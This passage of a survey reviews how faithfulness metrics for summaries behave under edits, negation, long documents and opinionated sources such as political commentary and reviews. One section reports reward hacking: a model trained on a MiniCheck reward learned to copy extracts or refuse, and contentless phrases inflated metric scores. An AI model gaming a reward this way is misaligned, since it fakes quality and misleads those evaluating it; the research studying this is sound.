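SummaC was only slightly better than ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. AlignScore was not tested because it did not exist yet. BARTScore, which measures the probability a summarisation model assigns to the summary given the source, was the most consistent metric but had a mediocre ROC-AUC. Suppose a metric scores every flawed summary 0.01 below its original, while the originals' scores differ by more than that from article to article. Its consistency is 100%, but with *n* articles its ROC-AUC is only (*n* + 1) / (2*n*), or 0.505 for 100 articles. An editor could use such a metric to choose between two summaries of the same editorial, but not to decide whether either is good enough to publish.

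SummaC's accuracy also depended on the type of error. It scored the flawed version lower in 75.8% of pairs where the error was a wrong name taken from the article, 61.2% where it was a wrong verb or other predicate taken from the article, and 46.9% where a pronoun or similar word referred to the wrong person or thing. The last figure is probably so low because SummaC scores each summary sentence in isolation, so it has no way to determine whom "he" refers to. The same problem would arise with a summary of a debate that names each speaker once and then uses pronouns.

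When workers could choose, they sometimes introduced subtler errors. One article described a burglary through an elevator shaft that several businesses shared. When one worker changed "elevator shaft" to "staircase", nine of the 12 metrics gave the flawed summary a lower score. When another changed "communal" to "private", only four metrics lowered the score, and SummaC was not one of them.

### Real corrections and harmless rewrites

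In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) started with unfaithful summaries by language models that people had corrected by hand. They compared the effect of these corrections on metric scores with the effect of eight kinds of rewrite by a GPT-4 model. Seven of the rewrites should preserve the meaning: paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening, replacing words with synonyms, reducing the range of vocabulary, reordering sentences, and rephrasing with a negation. The eighth adds an irrelevant sentence from the source.

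The experiments tested SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, UniEval, MiniCheck, QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA, an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4o-mini for a rating. SummaC-Conv and QuestEval scores did not meaningfully rise after a person corrected the summary. AlignScore and UniEval responded to corrections, but they and SummaC-Conv also reacted strongly to harmless rewrites. MiniCheck's main weakness was negation, which UniEval shared. Both often gave lower scores to harmless rephrasings, such as changing a statement that the author had the wrong day for an ACT test to one that the author "did not realize" the test was not on the expected day. Only ChatGPT-DA reliably gave corrected summaries higher scores and mostly kept its scores unchanged after other edits.

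For every metric except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA, adding the irrelevant source sentence raised the score, often by as much as correcting the error did. This can happen when a metric averages sentence scores. If three summary sentences score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.6. Adding a copied sentence that scores 1 raises the average to 0.7, and so does a partial correction that raises the worst sentence from 0.2 to 0.5. The error is still there after the copied sentence is added, so someone who wants to know whether the summary misleads readers would draw the wrong conclusion from the higher score, even though a larger share of the summary is supported.

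LLM judges may err for a different reason, by relying on what they already know instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave an LLM judge Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims. In 3.1% of cases, the judge preferred a true but unsupported summary to a false one that the altered article supported. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases. The error is rare, but it is a concern for opinionated sources, because a faithful summary of a column full of dubious claims has to repeat them.

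Other LLM judges have done worse on simple edits. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) appended up to five sentences from unrelated documents to summaries of scientific papers. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, coherence ratings fell as expected, but ratings for consistency with the source did not reliably fall, even though the source supported none of the added sentences. FActScore, which has the model check one fact at a time, passed this test. The team also had a model lengthen or shorten summaries without changing their content, and most of the judges' ratings moved steadily in one direction. They measured this with rank correlations, which can reach 1 even when the changes are tiny, so the effect may have been small.

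### Easy and hard cases

A metric might agree with human labels on a benchmark mainly because faithful summaries there share more words with their sources. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from superficial features alone, including shared word pairs, shared names, similarity of meaning between sentences, the proportion of new words, and the length of the source relative to the summary. They then classed test summaries as "easy" if the network labelled them correctly and confidently, "hard" if it got them wrong with any real confidence, and "medium" otherwise.

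All six metrics had their highest ROC-AUC on easy summaries. Scores for SummaC-Conv and QuestEval fell sharply on medium summaries, while those for AlignScore, UniEval, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA fell less. All six metrics performed poorly on hard summaries.

This fits the suspicion that metrics rely on superficial cues, but doesn't prove it. Summaries with wrong human labels would also collect in the hard group, because a network that judges one correctly is marked wrong, as is a good metric. Still, many summaries of opinion would probably belong in the hard group. "A rent cap will stop new building" copies seven words in a row from the rent-cap editorial, so superficial features suggest that it is faithful, and its only error is omitting "Landlords say".

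### Raising a score without improving the summary

If metrics respond to superficial cues, someone could use those cues to inflate scores. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document" and "document discusses". They then scored two texts as if they were summaries, the fragment "the document discusses" and a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, though neither contains any information from the source.

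Replacing a summary with one of these phrases raised scores by more than 0.2 on average for SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending a phrase to the real summary raised them by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a genuine correction. The gains were often larger than the difference between summaries by GPT-4 or Gemini and summaries by much smaller models. ChatGPT-DA hardly reacted. The researchers picked out these examples because they are striking:

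| Metric | Summary | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition. | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding offers benefits in terms of confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | Water exhibits a phenomenon known as 'structural memory.' | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

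For UniEval and MiniCheck, the last column is the average of the previous two. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, that average is only about 0.63, so the added phrase must have had another effect.

A fair objection is that these metrics were not trained on such odd input. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people use them on any summary a model might produce. The objection is also weaker for opinion than for news, because a summary of an editorial may naturally begin "The article discusses". If the metrics give that wording higher scores, a vague summary that names the topic could outscore one that states the writer's position.

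### Long documents and the trouble with negation

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless rewrites, except reordering, with much longer source texts. They used GPT-4o to rewrite human-written summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and collections of computer science papers. The sources averaged from about 6,000 tokens for the stories to nearly 15,000 for the papers.

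Six metrics scored the results. Most of them can't take in such long sources, so the researchers searched the source for the sentences most similar to each summary sentence and gave the metric short passages around them. They then combined the scores as AlignScore does. These are the mean scores for the court judgments:

| Metric | Original | Para-phrased | Simplified | Synonyms | Less varied words | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
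|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

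Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the average summary would pass AlignScore's test before paraphrasing but fail it afterward. This weakness likely comes from the underlying models. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024) found that NLI models have trouble with logically and semantically equivalent sentences.

The comparison with MiniCheck is not entirely fair, because a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck received the whole document, while AlignScore's 0.52 comes from passages with only one sentence on either side of each match. With two sentences on either side, AlignScore's score for the original summaries rose to 0.64, and it normally uses even longer chunks. SummaC-ZS hardly benefited from longer passages.

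AlignScore's scores moved much less on the stories and the scientific papers, but they were low to begin with. The original summaries averaged 0.18 and 0.21, even though people had written them. Scores that low have little room to fall, so their stability is weak evidence that the metric is reliable.

Negation changed the scores most. On the court judgments, MiniCheck fell from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval from 0.82 to 0.39, with large drops on the other two datasets. Mujahid and colleagues had asked GPT-4o for "logically equivalent negations" and treat the drops as failures of the metrics. But when they used an NLI model to compare the rewrites with the original summaries, it labelled 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, compared with at most about 5% for any other type of rewrite. They argue that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps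 its meaning. Their own example undermines this defence, because the rewrite changes the claim that certain neural networks "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" to the claim that they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics".

If many of the negations reversed the meaning, the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval were correct. AlignScore might then be the faulty metric, since its average for the stories rose from 0.18 to 0.20. Nobody labelled the rewrites by hand, so the experiment can't show which metrics failed. The ACT example from 2024 is better evidence that MiniCheck and UniEval mishandle equivalent negations, because its two versions mean nearly the same thing.

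### The edits that matter most for opinion

None of these experiments used editorials, campaign speeches, product reviews or debates as sources. The 2024 experiment with human corrections drew on a collection that includes some Reddit posts, and another used court judgments, which do argue a case, but neither reports separate results for opinions. *FactSim* (2026), which proposes a metric for summaries of reviews, includes only a toy test with negated, paraphrased and expanded sentences. Ri and colleagues tested opinionated text more directly by planting errors in summaries of political opinion.

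Negation can reverse a stance with one word. "The council should not reject the cap" is close to the editorial's thesis, while "The council should not pass the cap" is its opposite. A metric that penalises every "not" will reject the first sentence, and one that is insensitive to the word will accept the second. An experiment needs both kinds of edit to distinguish these failures, and a person needs to confirm which edits keep the editorial's stance and which reverse it.

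Hedging is a second concern, and there is some evidence of how often models change it, which editing experiments can't provide. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models rewrite scientific findings as news. Another model, whose judgements agreed reasonably well with people's, compared the certainty of each finding with that of its rewrite. Certainty changed in 44% to 75% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them. In one paraphrase, happiness at having a child "may be strongest" the first time became "is strongest". Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Only 4% to 16% of the rewrites showed a clear shift, so most of the changes were slight.

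Belem and colleagues did not run SummaC or AlignScore on these rewrites. In principle, an entailment model should penalize "is" where the source has "may be", since the stronger claim doesn't follow. *BUMP* includes an edit in the other direction, in which a worker changed "has signed" to "is considering signing" in a summary about the footballer Jordan Henderson's contract. Scores fell on eight of 12 metrics. They fell on all 12 when another worker wrote that Henderson had discouraged a team-mate whom he had in fact urged to sign.

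Loaded words make it harder to say which edits are harmless. Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015) point out in *Connotation Frames* that "x violated y" casts x as an antagonist and y as a victim. A synonym that reports the same event may not. The stress tests count an unchanged score as a success when a program swaps in synonyms, which is reasonable for a court's procedural findings. But if the program changes "thrown out of their homes" to "made to leave their homes", an unchanged score means that the metric failed to detect the loss of force. A metric whose score never changes with rewording can't detect changes in tone, so readers who want the tone preserved may even count a good result on these tests against it.

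Neither list of rewrites includes deleting an attribution such as "Landlords say", and *BUMP* has no category for this among its specified errors, although it is one of the easiest edits to make and one of the most damaging to a summary of an argument.

### When the score becomes a training target

Training a model to maximise a metric's score can accidentally expose the kinds of weaknesses that researchers look for when they edit summaries. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the percentage of sentences in the answer that MiniCheck classified as supported. They also tried two common safeguards, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying.

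| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Each time, the reward rose but the answers got worse. With the reward alone, the model mostly copied short extracts. The drift penalty stopped copying from increasing but more than doubled refusals. The copying penalty made the model decline most questions.

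The incentive to copy follows from simple arithmetic. If a share *ρ* of the sentences are copies, and copied and original sentences have support at rates *c* and *a*, then

reward = *a* + *ρ*(*c* − *a*).

In one set of human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of the others. If a model is rewarded for the share of its sentences that are supported, and it copies a fraction *ρ* of them, its expected reward at these rates is 0.878 + 0.103*ρ*. It can therefore gain up to about ten percentage points by copying more, without getting any better at writing accurate sentences. Pham and colleagues got better results by giving credit only to supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added information beyond the question. Their work concerns question answering, but training a summariser on a support score would create the same incentive to copy.

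To try to make the training target harder to exploit, Ye and colleagues train only on pairs of summaries that two imperfect metrics rank the same way. SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs. The summariser learns directly from the remaining preferences, without a numerical reward.

BART, an older summariser, gained the most, with its average AlignScore on XSum rising from 61.9 to 86.6 out of 100. Newer models started higher and gained less, with LLaMA rising from 86.1 to 88.7 and DeepSeek from 82.5 to 83.2. Training on one metric sometimes lowered the score. On Reddit posts, using SummaC-Conv alone lowered DeepSeek's score from 89.1 to 85.6 in one setting, while using both metrics with the filter raised it to 90.9. The filter usually helped, though GPT-J did better on Reddit posts without it.

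All of these gains are in automatic scores, and no human ratings confirm them. When Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare overall quality, it preferred the summaries produced before this training in seven of eight comparisons, mainly because they contained more detail. The trained summarisers had apparently learned to leave out details they might get wrong. That may be sensible for a one-sentence news summary, but it could cause a summary of an editorial to omit the rebuttal.

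Requiring two metrics to agree removes only the mistakes they don't share. SBERTScore finds the closest source sentence for each summary sentence and averages the results, just as SummaC-ZS does with entailment, and SummaC-Conv also scores only the sentences present in the summary. If one summary reported the rent-cap editorial's thesis and another reported only its concession, both metrics would find a good match for each. Both might well score the concession summary higher, and the pair would then pass the filter and train the summariser to prefer the misleading summary.

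## Tests on political opinion and product reviews

Researchers have tested faithfulness metrics on two kinds of opinionated source text, political commentary and customer reviews. In the most direct test, Ri and colleagues planted errors in summaries of political opinion and looked at how the scores changed. Their sources come from PoliSum, a dataset that Deas and McKeown (2024) introduced in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*.

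PoliSum covers 907 controversies in US politics. Its material comes from The Flip Side, a website that collects excerpts from left-leaning and right-leaning commentators on an issue and publishes a one-sentence summary of each side. Each side has about five excerpts, and the two sides together total about 1,300 tokens, roughly the length of a news article.

### Planting errors in political summaries

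Ri's team gave 50 sets of excerpts to five graduate students, who highlighted the passages that best expressed each argument, with at most one key point per excerpt. A language model then rewrote each highlighted passage as a one-sentence key point. To make a summary, the researchers combined some of these genuine points with false ones, which either reversed a genuine point or came from commentators on the opposing side.

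This produced 370 summaries. Because the researchers had chosen the points, they could work out each summary's true coverage (the share of the source's key points that it includes) and true faithfulness (the share of its own points that are genuine). One of their examples concerns left-leaning criticism of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida:

| Point | Where it comes from | Faithful summary | Flawed summary |
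|---|---|---|---|
| DeSantis has authoritarian tendencies | Source | Included | Included |
| His claim that Florida is the freest state conflicts with its restrictions | Source | Included | Included |
| His plan for an election police force threatens democracy | Source | Included | Reversed into praise for the plan |
| Trump should put the party's prospects above his pride | Other side | – | Included |

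If these three genuine points are all the key points in the source, the faithful summary scores 1 on both measures. The flawed summary scores 2/3 on coverage and 2/4 on faithfulness. Its mistakes are serious because a reader would think that DeSantis's critics admired his election police.

### AlignScore did well and SummaC did not

The table compares the scores with true faithfulness. The last column gives the correlation with coverage, which a pure faithfulness metric should not measure. The LLM judge is Mistral-7B, a small open model, prompted to rate each summary from 1 to 5.

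| Metric | Correlation, faithfulness | Winrate, faithfulness | Correlation, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.706 | 0.537 ± 0.091 | 0.462 |
| AlignScore | 0.650 | 0.773 ± 0.061 | 0.261 |
| UniEval | 0.629 | 0.768 ± 0.054 | 0.267 |
| MiniCheck | 0.578 | 0.747 ± 0.074 | 0.099 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.366 | 0.655 ± 0.020 | 0.073 |
| ROUGE-L (precision) | 0.333 | 0.714 ± 0.076 | -0.169 |
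| FineSurE | 0.084 | 0.216 ± 0.072 | 0.271 |
| SummaC | -0.016 | 0.315 ± 0.066 | 0.028 |

AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck did well on both measures, although their developers had validated them mainly on news and other factual text. These results suggest that some faithfulness metrics still work on opinionated text. SummaC's scores, however, were unrelated to faithfulness.

AlignScore's winrate for coverage was 0.503, almost exactly chance. This confirms for political opinion that AlignScore cannot detect omissions, as its formula suggests. An editor who used it to choose between two summaries would usually get the more faithful one, but could not tell from the scores which was more complete.

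ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the summary's wording appears in the source in the same order, picked the more faithful summary 71% of the time, not far behind AlignScore's 77%. A point borrowed from the other side tends to bring in words that the source doesn't contain, such as "Trump" or "the House" in a summary of complaints about Florida. Some of the planted errors were therefore probably easy to detect without understanding the argument, which is a reason for some caution about these results. AlignScore's advantage is much clearer in the correlations, at 0.650 against 0.333 for ROUGE-L.

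### How a high correlation can go with a poor winrate

The LLM judge had the highest correlation in the table but a winrate barely above chance. Differences between sources can raise a correlation without affecting winrate, but ties probably explain more of the gap.

A judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5 often gives two summaries of the same source the same score. Suppose four summaries have a true faithfulness of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the judge gives them 4, 4, 2 and 2. The rank correlation is 0.89, because the judge has separated the better half from the worse half. But it ranks only four of the six pairs correctly and ties the other two. If ties count as failures, the winrate is 4/6, or 0.67. With more ties, the winrate could easily fall below 0.5.

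Ri and colleagues define winrate as the share of pairs ranked correctly, so a tie presumably does count as a failure. Their results for other judges support this reading. Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.735, higher than any metric in the table, but a winrate of only 0.343. A judge that put most pairs in the wrong order could hardly have such a high correlation, whereas one that tied most of them could. If so, 0.5 is the right baseline only for metrics that rarely produce ties, and the paper's conclusion that LLM judges are unreliable for faithfulness is too strong. A judge with finer scores might have done much better. (An appendix gives slightly lower figures for the Mistral judge, 0.646 and 0.498, which don't affect the argument.)

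The judge's prompt causes a separate problem. It defines faithfulness as the absence of unsupported claims, but also tells the model to consider in its score whether the summary omits major arguments. The judges' scores reflected this instruction. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, the "faithfulness" score correlated more strongly with coverage (0.712) than with faithfulness (0.670). Measuring only whether a summary misreports its source would require a different prompt.

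### A hypothesis about SummaC's failure

SummaC may have failed because of the summaries' structure rather than their opinion content. The faithful DeSantis summary joins three points, each from a different excerpt, in one 39-word sentence. SummaC compares that sentence with one source sentence at a time, and none of them can entail all three points. The score should therefore be low for both this summary and the flawed one, which is a single 46-word sentence. The experiment was not designed to test this hypothesis.

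In PoliSum, Deas and McKeown had 11 models summarise each political side in one sentence. SummaC's average score was between 23 and 30 out of 100 for every model on both sides, from the small and rather weak T5 to GPT-4o. Sentences copied from the source averaged 89. SummaC evidently responded to copying but hardly distinguished between summaries that combined several points. AlignScore showed a much wider gap between models, giving T5 12.0 and GPT-4o 41.0 for the left-leaning summaries.

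AlignScore's good results count against the hypothesis. Its chunks hold about 350 tokens, and one side's excerpts average about 650, so a single chunk often can't hold all the evidence for a three-point sentence either. Perhaps a chunk that covers two of the three points is enough to produce a useful difference in the score, or perhaps AlignScore's model is better at this kind of text. SummaC did much better on interviews and council meetings in the MiniCheck benchmark, where it received paragraphs instead of single sentences, which again suggests that the size of the pieces matters.

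SummaC's winrate of 0.315 also needs explaining, since random scoring would give about 0.5. The paper's appendix lists SummaC's default NLI model but doesn't specify whether the researchers used SummaC-ZS or SummaC-Conv. If they used SummaC-Conv, ties could explain the low winrate. SummaC-Conv sorts entailment probabilities into 50 bins. When no source sentence comes close to entailing a one-sentence summary, all the probabilities fall into the lowest bin, so all such summaries of the same source get the same score. With SummaC-ZS, exact ties should be rare, so a winrate of 0.315 would mean that less faithful summaries tended to score higher.

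Researchers could test whether long sentences cause SummaC's failure by splitting each summary into its separate points and scoring them one by one. If long sentences are the cause, SummaC should then perform better. If it still fails, the NLI model itself is the more likely cause.

### What the planted errors leave out

Every planted error in this test is a false statement about what the commentators argued. The test deliberately excludes changes of tone, such as turning "threatens democracy" into "raises some concerns", so it does not measure whether a metric detects when a summary weakens a claim. It also has no summaries that report a commentator's claim as fact, so AlignScore's good result provides little evidence about how well it detects attribution errors. The test counts each false point equally, although reversing the main thesis misleads readers far more than adding a stray remark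 from the other side.

The 370 summaries come from only 50 sets of excerpts, and the margins of error are wide enough that AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck are effectively tied on winrate.

The test also has no comparison with neutral text, so it can't show whether opinion makes the metrics less accurate. Researchers would need to build summaries in the same way from sources without opinion, with the same number of points, similar lengths and equally obvious errors. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether AlignScore's 0.650 would have been higher for news reports, or whether SummaC would have failed on those as well.

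### Ratings of real summaries by political science students

Metrics may find it easier to catch planted errors than to judge ordinary summaries by capable models, which are rarely wrong so plainly. Deas and McKeown provide some evidence on this. They asked six political science students to rate summaries by GPT-4o, Mixtral and Mistral, along with the human-written references, for 40 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning cases. Two students rated each summary on a four-point scale for five qualities:

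- **Stance:** whether it has the right attitude, for or against.
- **Object:** whether it identifies what the commentators are for or against.
- **Intensity:** whether the attitude is as strong as in the source. "Criticizes", for instance, is stronger than "is skeptical of".
- **Consensus:** whether it conveys how far the commentators agree.
- **Reasoning:** whether the source supports the reasons it gives.

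The researchers compared the ratings with metric scores using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two orderings rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Tau is usually smaller than Spearman's coefficient. For example, for the orderings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, while Spearman's coefficient is 0.8.

| Quality | SummaC, left | SummaC, right | AlignScore, left | AlignScore, right |
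|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Object | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | -0.01 |
| Intensity | 0.05 | -0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Consensus | 0.01 | -0.01 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning | -0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

SummaC's correlations are all close to zero. AlignScore's are mostly positive but never exceed 0.20, far below the 0.650 it achieved with planted errors, even allowing for the different coefficient. AlignScore is not meant to measure stance, object, intensity or consensus, so their low values are not very surprising. But the correlations for reasoning, which comes closest to faithfulness, were no higher than the rest.

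Deas and McKeown also tested tools made to measure stance and intensity, but the tools' scores had correlations of only -0.10 to 0.09 with the corresponding ratings. Since even a stance classifier failed to match ratings of stance, the differences between the summaries may be too slight, or the ratings too noisy, for any metric to do well.

AlignScore does better when scores are averaged over many summaries. The students rated GPT-4o highest for stance (3.2), followed by Mixtral (3.0) and Mistral (2.4). AlignScore ranked the models in the same order for both left- and right-leaning summaries, though on the right GPT-4o led Mixtral by only 0.1 out of 100. SummaC reversed the order on both sides. Three models are too few to prove much, but a second comparison also favours AlignScore. In the main experiment, each model received excerpts from both sides and had to summarise one, and Mistral drew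 on the wrong side about as much as the correct one. When Mistral received only the relevant side, which ruled out this error, its average AlignScore for left-leaning summaries rose from 30.1 to 52.1. The average for GPT-4o, which rarely confused the sides, rose only from 41.0 to 44.2. Mistral's average SummaC score barely changed, from 25.5 to 26.3.

AlignScore could be very inconsistent on individual summaries. Llama-3.0-70B summarised reactions to Attorney General William Barr's testimony about the Mueller report. According to its summaries, the left believed that Barr had deliberately misled the public, and the right believed that he had acted properly and that Democrats were treating him unfairly. Deas and McKeown found no noticeable errors in either summary, but AlignScore gave the first 0.8 out of 100 and the second 94.4. A user who rejected summaries below a threshold would therefore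 have discarded a good one. Such extreme scores can occur because a one-sentence summary has no other sentences to offset an extreme probability from AlignScore.

As in that example, left-leaning summaries scored lower on average. GPT-4o's summaries scored 41.0 on AlignScore for the left and 51.8 for the right, and most models showed a significant gap in the same direction on both AlignScore and SummaC. Deas and McKeown suggest that the metrics may be politically biased. The students' ratings give this some support, since they showed no significant difference in quality between the sides. However, none of the six students described themselves as conservative, and the two sides' excerpts may differ in other ways, such as how directly the writers state their views. BLEURT and BERTScore, which compare a summary with the human-written reference, mostly favoured the left. Whatever the cause, applying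 a single AlignScore threshold to both sides would reject more summaries of left-leaning opinion.

Deas and McKeown also conclude that all 11 models have trouble being faithful, because their summaries scored much lower than sentences copied from the source, which scored 97 on AlignScore. That inference is weak because copied sentences match the source by definition, so they would outscore even a perfect summary in new words.

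### Using the scores to write better summaries

Ri and colleagues went on to use automatic scores to improve summaries of political opinion. They began with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tried two methods:

1. **Reranking.** Llama writes nine summaries. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-14B, scores each for coverage and faithfulness, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.
2. **Preference training.** The researchers pair higher-scoring summaries with lower-scoring ones and train Llama to write more like the former. They repeated this ten times, using sources separate from those in the final test.

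They compared these with asking Llama for a single summary and with three more elaborate methods. In one, Llama criticised and revised its own summary. In another, several copies of the model debated. The third changed how much attention the model gave each excerpt.

Four political science students then evaluated 75 summaries per method. For each summary, they listed its key points and those of the source, and marked which ones matched.

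| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Points included | Points omitted | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single summary | 0.347 | 0.642 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Reranking | 0.410 | 0.673 | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Preference training | 0.437 | 0.724 | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Preference training gave the best results on both measures, with reranking second. AlignScore ranked the two in the same order. Because it was not used in the training, this is some independent support for using it to compare systems. The improvement from reranking alone, from 0.642 to 0.673, is small for 75 summaries and could be partly due to chance. Revision and debate improved faithfulness only slightly, and changing the model's attention improved neither measure.

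When Pham and colleagues trained a model to maximise its MiniCheck score, it learned to copy short extracts or refuse to answer. Neither happened here. The share of four-word sequences in the summaries that don't appear in the source rose slightly, from 93.0% to 95.3%, and the summaries included more points than before. This is most likely because the training rewarded coverage as well as faithfulness, so a summary with little content could not score well. The result is encouraging for training summarisers on opinionated text, and unlike Ye and colleagues' gains on news and Reddit posts, it is supported by human ratings.

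The judge's success also helps to explain Qwen2.5-14B's faithfulness winrate of 0.519 in the earlier test. Reranking and preference training require a judge to choose among summaries of the same source, and if the judge had been guessing, the students would probably not have found the trained model's summaries more faithful. Ties do little harm here, since a reranking system can choose either of two equally good summaries, and only pairs with different scores are useful for training.

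But even the best summaries left out 2.5 key points on average, and more than a quarter of the points they included lacked support. Some of the paper's sample outputs also conflict on what the commentators think. From the same right-leaning excerpts on President Biden's student loan relief, the debate method produced a summary saying that the right considers the plan "a reasonable measure to help lower-income individuals", while the attention method produced one saying that the right considers it "a Band-Aid that will collapse". These can't both be fair accounts of the right's overall stance, but a commentator who concedes that the plan helps poorer borrowers before attacking it could supply text that matches each summary.

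### Reviews, where the majority matters

A summary of customer reviews, unlike a summary of an editorial, has to report what most of the reviewers think. In one set of Yelp reviews of a car wash, one customer writes that you "can't beat the price" and another calls it "Waaay overpriced". A metric based on the best match in the source will count either view as supported, even if seven of eight customers agree with the first.

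Shen and Wan (2023), in *OpinSummEval*, tested 26 automatic metrics on summaries of this kind. They took 100 sets of eight Yelp reviews and collected summaries from 14 systems, of which only one, GPT-3.5, was a modern language model. Two annotators rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- **Aspect relevance:** whether it covers the features that the reviews mainly discuss.
- **Self-coherence:** whether it avoids contradicting itself.
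- **Sentiment consistency:** whether it gives the reviewers' main sentiment about each feature.
- **Readability:** whether it is fluent and informative.

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 for sentiment consistency. Faithfulness was not among the criteria they rated, but sentiment consistency overlaps with it, because a summary that praises the food when most customers hated it misreports the reviews. However, a summary that repeats one customer's unusual opinion may have support in the source and still deserve a low rating for sentiment consistency.

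Shen and Wan measured Kendall's tau at two levels. At the system level, they averaged the scores for each of the 14 systems and compared the averages. At the summary level, they compared the 14 summaries of each set of reviews and then averaged over the sets. For sentiment consistency, BARTScore did best, with a tau of 0.77 at the system level and 0.34 at the summary level. An LLM judge using GPT-3.5 had 0.56 and 0.33. SummaC had 0.40 and 0.17 when it worked with whole documents, and 0.22 and 0.12 when it worked with sentences. ROUGE-1, which compared the summary with a human-written one, had -0.29 and 0.00. AlignScore was not among the 26 metrics they tested.

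One example shows how ROUGE could miss a reversed verdict. The human-written summary for a café says that the gyro meat "doesn't seem fresh" and advises readers to avoid it. T5's summary says that the meat is fresh, the service is great, and the writer will definitely be back. Its ROUGE scores were still above the average for T5 because it mentions the same things as the human summary.

Shen and Wan offer two explanations for SummaC's weak results. The first is that SummaC checks facts, while their ratings concern sentiment and the summary's own coherence. The second is that an NLI model has difficulty combining opinions scattered over several reviews. The better results with whole documents favour the second explanation, and they fit the hypothesis that sentence-by-sentence matching hurt SummaC on political opinion. Nobody rated faithfulness, which is a reason not to read these figures as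 a failure of faithfulness checking.

### A second review dataset, with ratings of faithfulness

In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of faithfulness. Their dataset, SummEval-OP, contains 13 summaries for each of 32 Amazon products, with eight reviews per product. For each product, a person wrote one summary, older summarisers produced three, and language models such as GPT-4 produced nine. Three master's students who specialised in summarising opinions rated each summary from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, relevance, faithfulness, aspect coverage, sentiment consistency and specificity. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, the reviews must support every piece of information in a summary, and a summary loses marks if it overgeneralises.

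The team compared automatic scores with these ratings and repeated the comparison on the Yelp data. The table shows how well the scores and ratings agree, measured by rank correlation across summaries of the same product or business and then averaged. "General prompt" is the team's own method, which uses the same instructions for any quality, with the user inserting the definition of the quality to be scored.

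| Metric | Sentiment, Yelp | Sentiment, Amazon | Faithfulness, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | -0.45 | -0.40 |
| BARTScore | 0.41 | -0.37 | -0.33 |
| SummaC | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| UniEval | – | – | 0.17 |
| G-Eval prompt, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| General prompt, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| General prompt, Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

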